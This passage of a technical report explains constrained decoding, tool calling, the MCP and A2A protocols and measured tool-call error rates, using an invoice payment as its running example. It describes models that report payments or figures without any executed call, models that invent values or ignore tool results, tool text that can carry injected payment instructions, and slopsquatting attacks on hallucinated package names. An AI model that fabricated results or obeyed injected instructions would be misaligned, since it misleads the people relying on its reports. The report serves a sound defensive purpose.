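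The loss was much smaller for a program that can use only valid JSON. Many of the correct answers in the first condition were in invalid JSON, so the share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong changed more, rising from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a program that retries after a parse error would not retry those. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the mask because its unconstrained JSON was so poor.

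Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when it was prompted for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema, although every output in both conditions was valid. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking in general is unlikely to be the cause, because if the model's own outputs already fitted the schema every time, an exact mask would have had almost nothing to block. Something else probably differed. For example, the engine might have accepted only one order of fields or one style of spacing, or had a bug. Ray does not identify the cause but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two serving programs enforced the schema. A developer who tests the model and the engine separately could miss an error like this.

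### A proof that masking cannot hurt

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) proves that masking cannot make a model less accurate if the prompt and the model's reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and the mask permits the correct answer.

Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by the combined probability of all the permitted tokens, here called *Z*ₜ at step *t* along the correct answer. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole answer under the mask:

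$$P_{\text{masked}}(y \mid x, r) = \frac{P(y \mid x, r)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

Every *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability. If the mask blocks any token the model might have written along the way, the correct answer becomes more likely.

In practice, the mask can exclude the correct answer. Suppose the publisher's schema limits the payee to a list of known suppliers. The mask then prevents the reader model from misspelling Calder Paper, but if an invoice comes from a new supplier, the mask forces the model to name the wrong company.

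Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. With the prompt and format held constant, masked output was at least as accurate as unmasked. But enforcing the format alone often did not improve accuracy. When Llama-3-8B reasoned freely on Last Letter and then gave its answer in JSON, it scored 53.6% with and without enforcement.

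Rules about the content of the answer helped more. Requiring exactly four letters raised Llama-3-8B's score to 71.0%. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, the answer became "oyaa".

Strict scoring accounts for some of the largest gains from masking. Gemma-2-9B's score on school mathematics in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking, but the parser had accepted only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs. The researchers counted a correct answer as a failure if it was inside a Markdown code fence, which most developers would strip.

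### How masking can reverse a preference

The proof deals with one correct answer at a time. It leaves open what masking does to the model's preference between two valid answers.

Suppose a model's first token is `a` with probability 0.9 or `b` with probability 0.1. The token `x` follows `a` with probability 0.01 and follows `b` with probability 1. Only `ax` and `bx` are valid.

On its own, the model writes `ax` with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and `bx` with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. All its other outputs are invalid. Software that discards invalid outputs and tries again will end up with `bx` about 92% of the time (0.1 / 0.109).

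Masking instead permits both `a` and `b` at the first step, since each can lead to a valid string, so the model outputs `a` 90% of the time. At the second step the mask permits only `x`.

| Output | Model alone | With masking | Discarding and retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ax` | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| `bx` | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Masking did not lower the probability of either valid string, as follows from the proof. But the model alone was eleven times as likely to write `bx` as `ax`, and with the mask it was nine times as likely to write `ax` as `bx`. The product of the *Z* values is 1 for `bx` and 0.01 for `ax`, so masking left the probability of `bx` unchanged and multiplied that of `ax` by 100. All the probability of the invalid strings went to `ax`.

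Whether this is harmful depends on what the developer would have done instead. Suppose `bx` is the correct answer. A program that makes one attempt and treats invalid output as a failure succeeds 10% of the time, with or without the mask. A program that retries without the mask until the output is valid succeeds 92% of the time but needs about nine attempts on average. If `ax` is correct, masking works better than either a single unmasked attempt or retrying.

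The £12 record can arise in the same way. If the reader model nearly always writes the amount with a comma and only occasionally as 12480.00, the mask makes £12 the most likely record, even though the model would hardly ever have written it on its own. Discarding outputs that don't fit the format and retrying would usually give the publisher £12,480.

Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right about a single attempt with a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning. Tam and colleagues measured something broader, because asking for a format changes the prompt, and a mask that covers the reasoning can change the reasoning too. For example, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, because it wrote placeholders instead of the calculation. It lost under three points when the prompt only requested XML, and none when the decoder enforced JSON.

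The proof does not cover such cases, and Nguyen and colleagues say that constraints on reasoning can help or harm. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but Qwen3.5-4B scored 6.6 points lower on a set of competition problems.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Researchers have tried to get the result of retrying without the extra computation. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) defines the goal as sampling output that always fits the grammar while preserving the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid strings.

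To achieve this, the software has to multiply the probability of each permitted token by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would finish a valid string. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance "expected future grammaticality". In the example, it is 0.01 after `a` and 1 after `b`. The corrected weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which scale up to 8.3% and 91.7%, the same probabilities as with retrying.

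A real model has far too many possible continuations to add up, so the software has to estimate. ASAp, a method from the 2024 paper, starts with ordinary masking. It records the invalid continuations it encounters and subtracts their probability, so later samples come closer to the target. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this is slow when a model can make many different errors, because ASAp has to encounter each one before it can remove it.

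A newer method does the estimating in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes SHIM, a small model trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar. SHIM uses the next token and the engine's current position in the grammar, which the engine already tracks, to predict whether the output will end up valid. For the full versions of SHIM, the gap between the resulting probabilities and the target, measured by KL divergence, was a quarter to a fifth of the gap for masking. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

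The tests used logical formulas and database queries, and closeness to the model's own probabilities is not the same as accuracy. If the reader model gives £10,400 a higher probability than £12,480, a perfect correction will keep that ranking even if £12,480 is right. Lee and colleagues found that the mask caused much less of the loss than the request for a format did, which also limits how much any such method could gain.

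### Where to put the reasoning

The order of fields in a schema can affect a model's answer, even though a JSON parser ignores it, because the model writes the fields in sequence and each can draw only on what is already in the context. If the answer field comes first, or is the only field, a model without hidden thinking has to answer before it can write out any reasoning.

Fan found that GPT-4o solved 17.0% of the hard mathematics problems when the schema had only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field before the answer raised the score to 58.7%, slightly above the 56.3% for free text. Forcing a model to reply with a tool call can have the same effect as an answer-only schema. In Fan's test, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 60% to 10% because the model wrote only the call's arguments. In a smaller test by Ray on four small models, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5%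 with an added rationale field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

A reasoning field does not always make up for the loss. The open models that Lee and colleagues tested still did worse with one than in free text. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely before giving a JSON answer, with the mask on in both cases. Kurt got 77% from Llama-3-8B on the same task with a reasoning field. His prompt included a worked example in JSON, which Nguyen and colleagues' prompt lacked. That may explain much of the gap, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

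For a hard question, it is safer to let the model reason in free text or in a hidden scratchpad and apply the mask only to the final record. Both steps can happen in one call, as when Nguyen and colleagues switched the mask on partway through a response, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

If the publisher adds fields for the net amount and the tax, as the arithmetic check requires, it should put them before "amount" so that the reader model has both figures in its context when it writes the total. None of these experiments used invoices, so the publisher would have to try both orders on its own past invoices to find out whether the order matters.

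## How do models call tools and pass work to one another?

Once the record is correct, the acting model still has to turn it into a payment to Calder Paper, but a language model can only write text. In tool calling, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the application (the program that runs the model) decides whether to carry it out.

### One payment, step by step

The application first puts a definition of each available tool in the acting model's context, next to the record and the payment rules. The publisher's payment tool might have this definition:

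```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Schedules a payment to a supplier. Uses the account on file if no account is given.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Total including tax" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
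      "account": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount", "currency", "date"]
  }
}
```

The model receives only the tool's name, description and schema, as tokens like any other text. It never receives the code behind the tool.

The model then continues the text. It can write an ordinary reply, a call to `pay_invoice`, or a call to another tool that refers the invoice to a person. Training has made a call the likely continuation when a tool fits the task. Here the model writes:

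```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Calder Paper",
    "amount": 12480.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "date": "2027-01-15"
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet. If the application crashed at this point, Calder Paper would get nothing.

The application parses the call, finds the tool by name and checks the arguments against the schema. Constrained decoding can enforce much of the schema as the model generates the call, but the application can also check facts that aren't in the schema, such as whether Calder Paper is an approved supplier, whether the publisher has already paid for order 7731, and whether a payment this large needs a person's approval.

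If the call passes, ordinary software runs it. The payment function logs in to the bank with the publisher's credentials, which never enter the model's context, and schedules the transfer. The application then adds a tool result to the context:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "payment_id": "P-2051",
  "status": "scheduled"
}
```

The identifier `call_1` links the result to the request, which matters when a model requests several tools at once. The application then runs the model again on the longer context. The model might call another tool to update the accounts, or write a message saying the payment is scheduled. The loop usually ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call or the application reaches its limit on calls.

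That result is the model's only information about the payment. If a bug made the payment function return "scheduled" without contacting the bank, nothing in the model's input would show the error.

### How models learned to use tools

Early systems relied on examples in the prompt to get models to call tools. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B a few worked examples that alternated between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the text that the action returned. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the model answered 27.4% correctly this way and 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts. It did slightly better, at 29.4%, when it reasoned without searching, so access to a tool did not guarantee a better answer.

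*Toolformer* (2023), by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call tools. The model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. Nobody had to label where a tool would help. But the model generated the calls for each tool separately, so it didn't learn to feed one tool's output into another.

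Later in 2023, Patil, Zhang and colleagues worked with a much larger set of tools in *Gorilla*, training a 7-billion-parameter model to write calls to 1,645 machine-learning functions from public collections. Some training prompts included a function's documentation, so that the model would learn to follow whatever documentation it received, even if the function had changed since training. The publisher relies on the same skill when it gives a model a definition of `pay_invoice` that the model has never seen before.

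Newer training covers whole tasks. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had trained its o3 and o4-mini models to use tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI prepared training examples. The company collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, simulated users and tool results, and kept the attempts that a judge model rated as successful. A model trained on whole tasks can learn to recover from an error on the fourth call of ten, which Toolformer's single calls could not teach.

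### JSON calls, programs and plain-language tasks

The `pay_invoice` call is easy to check because it states one action with exact values. The publisher's code can compare every argument with a rule before the application runs the call. However, each result goes back into the context, and the model has to run again before it can act on that result. The extra run is reasonable for one invoice, and for any action where a mistake would have serious consequences.

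It is wasteful for 200 invoices at the end of the month. A model that can write code could handle them all with a short program:

```python
for r in unpaid_records():
    if r.payee in approved and r.amount <= 15000:
        pay_invoice(r.payee, r.amount, r.currency, r.due_date)
    else:
        refer_to_person(r)
```

The records stay in the program's memory, and the model receives only what the program prints at the end. In an example from *Code execution with MCP*, a 2025 post by Anthropic, this approach and loading only the tool definitions the task needs together cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and also found success rates up to 20% higher with code than with JSON or text calls.

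A program is harder to check in advance. Software can confirm that the syntax is valid and that the program names only permitted functions, but the number of payments depends on data the program has not read yet. If the model wrote `>=` where it needed `<=`, the program would pay every large invoice and refer every small one. The application therefore has to run the program in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, and apply the usual checks to each payment as the program requests it.

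A model can also give another model a task in plain language, such as "Find out whether the delivery for order 7731 matches the invoice." Software can check the task's sender, recipient and length, but not how the receiving model will interpret "matches", which might cover quantities, prices or both. Software can run the same checks as before on any tool calls the second model makes, but by then that model has already interpreted the task.

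Delegation usually raises the total number of tokens, because the second model needs its own instructions, tool definitions and documents. But it keeps the first model's context short, because only the answer comes back. Delegation makes sense when nobody can list the steps in advance, or when the second model has data or tools that the first lacks.

### Planning every call in advance

A model that needs several tools can plan one call, read the result and plan the next, as in ReAct. It can also write all the calls before any of them runs, using a placeholder wherever a later call needs an earlier result. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. When a call failed, the model that had planned ahead used the record of what had happened so far to write a new plan for the rest of the task.

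The researchers used about 3,000 questions. Roughly two thirds required a chain of queries to a structured knowledge base, drawn from four existing question sets. The others came from HotpotQA, and for these the only tools were two helper agents, one for searching and one for reasoning, which took short questions in plain language. Each model could make up to 30 calls per question. The table gives simple averages over the five question sets:

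| Model | Correct, all planned at once | Correct, one at a time | Input tokens, all at once | Input tokens, one at a time | Output tokens, all at once | Output tokens, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 68.1% | 21,579 | 47,073 | 483 | 181 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.7% | 75.0% | 16,208 | 44,663 | 2,563 | 4,775 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 71.6% | 16,987 | 34,627 | 655 | 244 |
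| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.2% | 69.1% | 16,401 | 52,705 | 891 | 476 |

Planning one call at a time used two to three times as many input tokens as planning ahead, because the model reread the tool definitions, examples and history at every step. The gap was widest on the question set with 27 tools. Many providers charge less for cached input, so the difference in price may be smaller. Planning ahead saved output tokens only for GPT-5-mini. The paper's text also reports a saving for Gemini-3-Flash, but its figures show an increase.

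On the HotpotQA questions, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini were both more accurate when they planned one step at a time than when they made a full plan first. Qwen3 scored 61.5% rather than 51.7%, and GPT-4.1-mini's improvement was small but significant. Only these questions used language models as tools, and the answers from those tools were presumably harder to predict. Otani and colleagues conclude that planning one step at a time has no consistent advantage in accuracy, which is fair for the knowledge-base questions.

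Gemini-3-Flash had the opposite problem. When it planned one call at a time, it repeated a call that had just failed, with the same arguments, on 45.5% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.9% when it planned ahead. These rates rose to 66.9% and 13.9% when the researchers made the search helper less reliable by giving it only the top result. They suspect that writing a whole new plan pushes the model to reconsider its strategy.

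All these calls looked up information, so a useless one wasted only tokens, but a mistaken payment loses money. Suppose the acting model plans to look up order 7731 and then pay for it, and the lookup shows that the publisher cancelled the order. Because the lookup succeeded, nothing triggers a new plan, and the next step still pays the invoice. A publisher that wants the savings could let the model plan all its lookups at once but require a new decision before each payment.

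### Connecting applications to tools through MCP

If the bank, the accounting service and the warehouse each describe their tools differently, the publisher needs a separate connector for each, and so does every other customer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives applications and tools a common message format.

The application that runs the model is the host. For each outside service, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that service's program, the server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to see into one another. The bank's server would receive the arguments of a payment call but not the publisher's payment rules, unless the model copied them into an argument.

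A client finds out which tools exist by sending a `tools/list` request, and the server returns definitions like the one for `pay_invoice`. The host combines the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model. When the model writes a call, the host intercepts it, according to the Model Context Protocol overview, and sends it through the right client:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
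  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Calder Paper",
      "amount": 12480.00,
      "currency": "GBP",
      "date": "2027-01-15"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer fields come from JSON-RPC, an older standard for running functions on another computer. A real request also carries some information about the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification says a person should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a host that pays invoices without asking anyone can still comply with the protocol.

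At first, tools returned text or media such as images. The revision of June 2025 added structured results, as the Model Context Protocol changelog records. A tool can now have an output schema as well as an input schema, and its server must return data that fits:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "{\"payment_id\":\"P-2051\",\"status\":\"scheduled\"}" }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "payment_id": "P-2051", "status": "scheduled" },
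  "isError": false
}
```

The result contains the same data twice so that older clients, which read only the text, still work. The server produces this data, so it is unrelated to structured output from a model, despite the similar name.

MCP also separates errors by how likely a model is to fix them. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to fix. A payment date in the past produces an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. The client should pass this result to the model, which can then retry with another date.

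### The July 2026 revision

Before July 2026, a client and a server using the Model Context Protocol began with a handshake and could then share a session, in which the server kept information from earlier requests. The project's 28 July revision removed both the handshake and sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it without information from earlier ones.

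Some tasks, such as filling a shopping basket, still need memory. For these, the server returns a handle, such as a short identifier for the basket, and the model copies it into later calls. The project's developers found that this works better than hidden sessions because the handle is visible to the model. The drawback is that the model has one more string to copy correctly. The current version of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* advises servers that require a login to check, on every call, that the caller may use the handle.

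The revision also changed how a tool gets information partway through a call. If the bank wanted confirmation of any payment above £10,000, its server would return a result marked `input_required` with the question. The host would ask a person, and the client would resend the original call with the answer.

Repeating a tool call can be dangerous when the call moves money. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that if a connection breaks before a result arrives, the client must resend the request under a new identifier. This is harmless for a weather forecast, but a bank may already have scheduled the payment when the connection failed. The publisher's payment tool would need its own way to recognise a repeat, such as the supplier's invoice number, which the definition of `pay_invoice` above does not include.

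Tool schemas may now contain any rule from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including some that model providers' schema modes do not enforce. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs whether or not the provider enforces the schema.

The Model Context Protocol is phasing out several features, including sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but developers of new servers should contact a model provider directly. The project reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main programming libraries, although automated systems often download the same library many times. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

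### Delegating to another company's agent

MCP suits a bank transfer, which has clear arguments and a clear result. A billing dispute is harder to describe that way. Suppose Calder Paper charged a customer for more paper than it delivered, and it handles such disputes with an agent, a system in which a model works through several steps using its own tools and records. Calder Paper would not want to show the customer those tools or records.

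The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises messages between such systems. Each agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file that describes what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* builds messages from parts, which can hold text, files or structured data. The publisher's acting model might send this one:

```json
{
  "messageId": "m-318",
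  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "We received less paper than you invoiced. Please check and send a corrected invoice." },
    { "data": { "order": "7731", "invoiced_total": 12480.00 } }
  ]
}
```

The user role means only that this side is making the request. No human need be involved.

Calder Paper's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a state. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), an active task is submitted or working, a paused task is waiting for more input or for authorisation, and a finished task is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Anything the task produces, such as a corrected invoice, is called an artifact. Since a dispute might take days, the publisher's software can check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the agent will send them.

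The publisher can inspect every call its own model makes, but A2A hides the other agent's tools, memory and plans. If that agent searches the wrong delivery record, the publisher sees only a task in the working state and, later, an artifact. Systems often use MCP and A2A together. For example, Calder Paper's agent could use MCP to search its delivery records and A2A to communicate with the publisher.

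Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM's rival protocol merged into it that August. The first stable version came out in March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporters, though an organisation can support a standard without using it much. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes Huawei's phone assistant using A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside apps.

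### Shared formats, different meanings

MCP and A2A settle the format of a message. People still have to explain what its contents mean, mostly in ordinary language.

Two examples in the Model Context Protocol documentation illustrate the problem. One weather tool returns the text "Temperature: 72°F". Another returns the number 22.5, with the unit, Celsius, given in a schema description. If the second tool returned 72 by mistake, the result would pass validation, because a validator checks that the value is a number but doesn't check it against the description. The publisher's `amount` field has the same weakness, since the fact that the figure includes tax is given only in a description.

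A2A's task states leave similar gaps. Calder Paper's agent might mark the dispute as completed after issuing a corrected invoice or after deciding that the original was right. The first stable version of A2A added signed agent cards, which let the publisher verify who issued a card, but not whether the agent is good at the work the card describes.

Neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates facts from instructions within a piece of text. An A2A text part or an MCP text result can contain a delivery date, a question, or a request to send money to a different account, all in the same field. The host decides how to present that text to the model. The MCP overview leaves this open on purpose, stating that the protocol "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context".

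## How often is a well-formed tool call wrong?

A call to `pay_invoice` can follow the protocol and fit the schema but still pay Calder Paper £10,400 instead of £12,480. In a 2026 test of 19 models, the best model mishandled about one in seven of the tasks that needed a tool. The result depends on which errors a test counts, how it detects them and which models it includes, so this figure is not a general error rate.

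### Seven kinds of error

Researchers classify these errors in different ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents and collects categories such as missing calls, repeated calls, wrong argument values and invented function names. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) also counts errors that a model makes after the tool has returned its result. The table combines the two lists.

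| Error | With Calder Paper's invoice | Would a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model opens a billing dispute instead of paying | No |
| Needless call | A clerk asks for the total, which is already in the context, and the model queries the bank | No |
| Missing call | The model reports a payment but never calls `pay_invoice` | No, there is no call to check |
| Wrong argument value | The model enters 10400.00 as the amount | No |
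| Invented name | The model calls `pay_supplier`, which does not exist, or looks up an order number that nobody issued | Only the tool name |
| Ignored result | A lookup shows that the publisher cancelled order 7731, and the model pays anyway | No |
| Fabricated result | The bank returns a payment number and a status, and the model adds a transfer time | No |

A schema can even make an error more likely. The publisher's payment tool requires a date, and some invoices don't have one. The model should ask someone for the date, but a study cited by Albayaydh and colleagues found that models tend to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent this, because once the model has started the call, the mask blocks it from closing the object without a date.

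### How a test decides that a call is right

The easiest way to check a call is to compare it with a reference answer. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with abstract syntax trees. A parser turns the call into a tree with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, and the grader compares the branches, so differences in spacing don't matter. The grader doesn't have to run the functions, so the method can cover thousands of them.

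A call can match the reference even if the real service would reject it. A correct answer can also be marked wrong. If the reference includes a lookup of order 7731 before the payment, a model that already has the order in its context will fail for skipping a lookup it didn't need.

The leaderboard's tasks range from single calls to long, multi-step jobs. Patil and colleagues found that the best models of the time excelled at single-turn calls but struggled with memory, decisions that depend on earlier results, and long tasks. A model's built-in tool-calling mode did not always help. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, in the category where a model has to choose among several functions, models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in built-in mode, compared with 21 times when they wrote calls as ordinary text.

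A grader can also run the call and compare the result with the expected one. This catches calls that a service would reject. It is less useful for catching wrong values, since `pay_invoice` returns "scheduled" whether the amount is 10400.00 or 12480.00. Services also change, so a correct call may return something different next month.

The third method checks the final state of the environment rather than the individual calls. In tau-bench, a 2024 test, a model handles simulated customer-service requests, and the grader checks whether it has left the system in the right state. Any sequence of calls that produces that state passes. For the publisher, such a test would check that the ledger contains one payment of £12,480 to Calder Paper. It would not detect that the model had first read another supplier's bank details, or that it had paid before checking the order and the payment happened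 to be correct. If the final state were wrong, the test also would not show which call caused the error.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that even strong models completed fewer than half of tau-bench's tasks and gave inconsistent results when they repeated a task. Those early scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

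To tell the errors apart, Soni wrote 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a made-up value that differs from anything the model is likely to remember. Any other figure in the model's answer therefore cannot have come from the tool. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but need none of them. A rule-based program and two language models labelled each answer, and a majority vote determined the final label.

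These are the results for seven of the 19 models. The last column covers the 250 tasks that needed no tool, and the others cover the 750 that did.

| Model | Correct use | No valid call | Result ignored | Details fabricated | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
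| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The other twelve were Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5, QwQ-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash, two Gemma 4 models and six more from the Qwen family. None was among the strongest models available by late 2026.

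On the tasks that needed a tool, the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B was not making a valid call. The two Llama models called tools on most of the questions that needed none, yet made no valid call on more than a fifth of those that needed one. Some of these failures may have been attempted calls that the software could not run, because Soni's category covers any answer without a valid, executed call. Size doesn't explain the needless calls, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made none.

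Models ignored tool results most often in finance. When Soni used only the rule-based labels and left out the Llama models, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. One possible reason is that models can recall approximate figures for many share prices and market values, and these may conflict with the figure from the tool. A model has no prior information about order 7731 that could conflict with the publisher's records, but it can recall that British value-added tax is normally 20%. If the rate changed and a tool returned the new one, the model might still calculate with the old one.

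Two small models outside the main comparison, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never made a valid call on the tasks that needed one, though the software that parses calls may have contributed to mistral-7b's failures. Some of their answers still gave plausible figures and named a tool as the source. A person who read only the answer would think the figures had come from a database. The application's log of executed calls would show whether a tool had run, so the publisher has good reason to confirm payments from the log instead of from the model's message.

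### The right tool with the wrong value

Soni's definition of correct use covers the choice of tool and the use of its result, but not the arguments. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) examined those more closely in *Agent Seer*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the definitions of seven sets of MCP tools, for software such as Slack and the version-control system Git, and had it write realistic user requests and the calls that should answer them. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded the calls.

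The judge agreed completely that a tool was necessary in 98% of the 391 graded records. It gave full marks for the choice of tool in 77% of records, but for the arguments in only 42%. Where the arguments fell short, the main fault was most often an inaccurate value (223 records), followed by an irrelevant argument (44). Wrong parameter names were the main fault in 11 records.

These figures describe how well a small, older model writes example calls, with no live user or running tool. A language model also judged what counted as an error. A judge from another company, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, gave the calls similar scores and also found that inaccurate values were the main problem, so the pattern at least doesn't depend on one judge.

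Scores tended to be lower for tools with more parameters. Git's tools had an average of 11.2 parameters, nearly all optional. Seven of the tools had a parameter called `ref`, which meant a starting point in one tool, something to compare against in another and an object to display in a third. The model usually picked the right tool and then filled in the wrong reference.

The publisher's payment tool has a similar weakness. The description of its `date` parameter gives only the format, YYYY-MM-DD. The parameter could mean the invoice date, the payment deadline or the day the money should leave the account. A longer description would probably prevent more errors than a stricter schema.

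Karumuri and colleagues found only three invented tool names in 893 calls. All three were real Git commands that were missing from the list of available tools. The model had presumably learned the commands in training. An application catches this error easily because it has no tool with that name to run.

### Files and modules that do not exist

Models invent names much more often inside the arguments, especially when they write code. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) studied 4,398 recorded runs in which a coding agent tried to fix a problem in a Python project. The paper called a tool call hallucinated if the call relied on something untrue of the agent's environment, such as a file that didn't exist.

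Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were hallucinated, and 43.9% of the runs had at least one. Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43.3% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules, packages or functions for another 41.9%. Most of the rest broke the rules of the agent's own tools. For example, one agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file with a command that takes a file name in that position, so the tool looked for a file called "100".

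The models behind these runs are old. Nebius collected the runs with open-weight models, in later rounds mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, according to its paper *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. One model trained on the data solved 19.2% of a sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing. Shan and colleagues also ran a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and their detector flagged 79 of its 475 runs, or 16.6%. The true figure may be higher, because the detector found only 72% of the hallucinated calls in a separate test.

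Before a call runs, the detector, StateMirror, extracts the call's assumptions, such as "this file exists", and checks them against the actual files and installed software. The median check takes 1.5 milliseconds, and 94% of its warnings in that test were correct. Three language models that judged the same calls were less accurate and typically took about 15 seconds or more. The publisher could similarly look up every order number and supplier in its own records before a payment goes ahead.

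### Invented packages

About 24% of the hallucinated calls that Shan and colleagues counted involved an unavailable import or package. That category includes both real packages that weren't installed and names the model made up, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model invented a package. They do cite earlier research finding that models often write code that refers to unpublished packages.

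When a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails harmlessly because the installer cannot find the package. But public registries, from which programmers download packages, generally let anyone publish under an unused name. An attacker who knows that models tend to produce a particular name can register it and upload malicious code. The next time a model invents that name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs with the agent's permissions. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

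The attacker needs only a package name that models produce repeatedly, not access to the model or to anything it reads. Once somebody has registered the package, checking that it exists no longer helps. A developer can instead restrict the agent to an approved list of packages and versions. If the publisher's acting model writes a program to pay 200 invoices, that program should not be able to install anything that isn't on the list.

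### When the tools are unreliable

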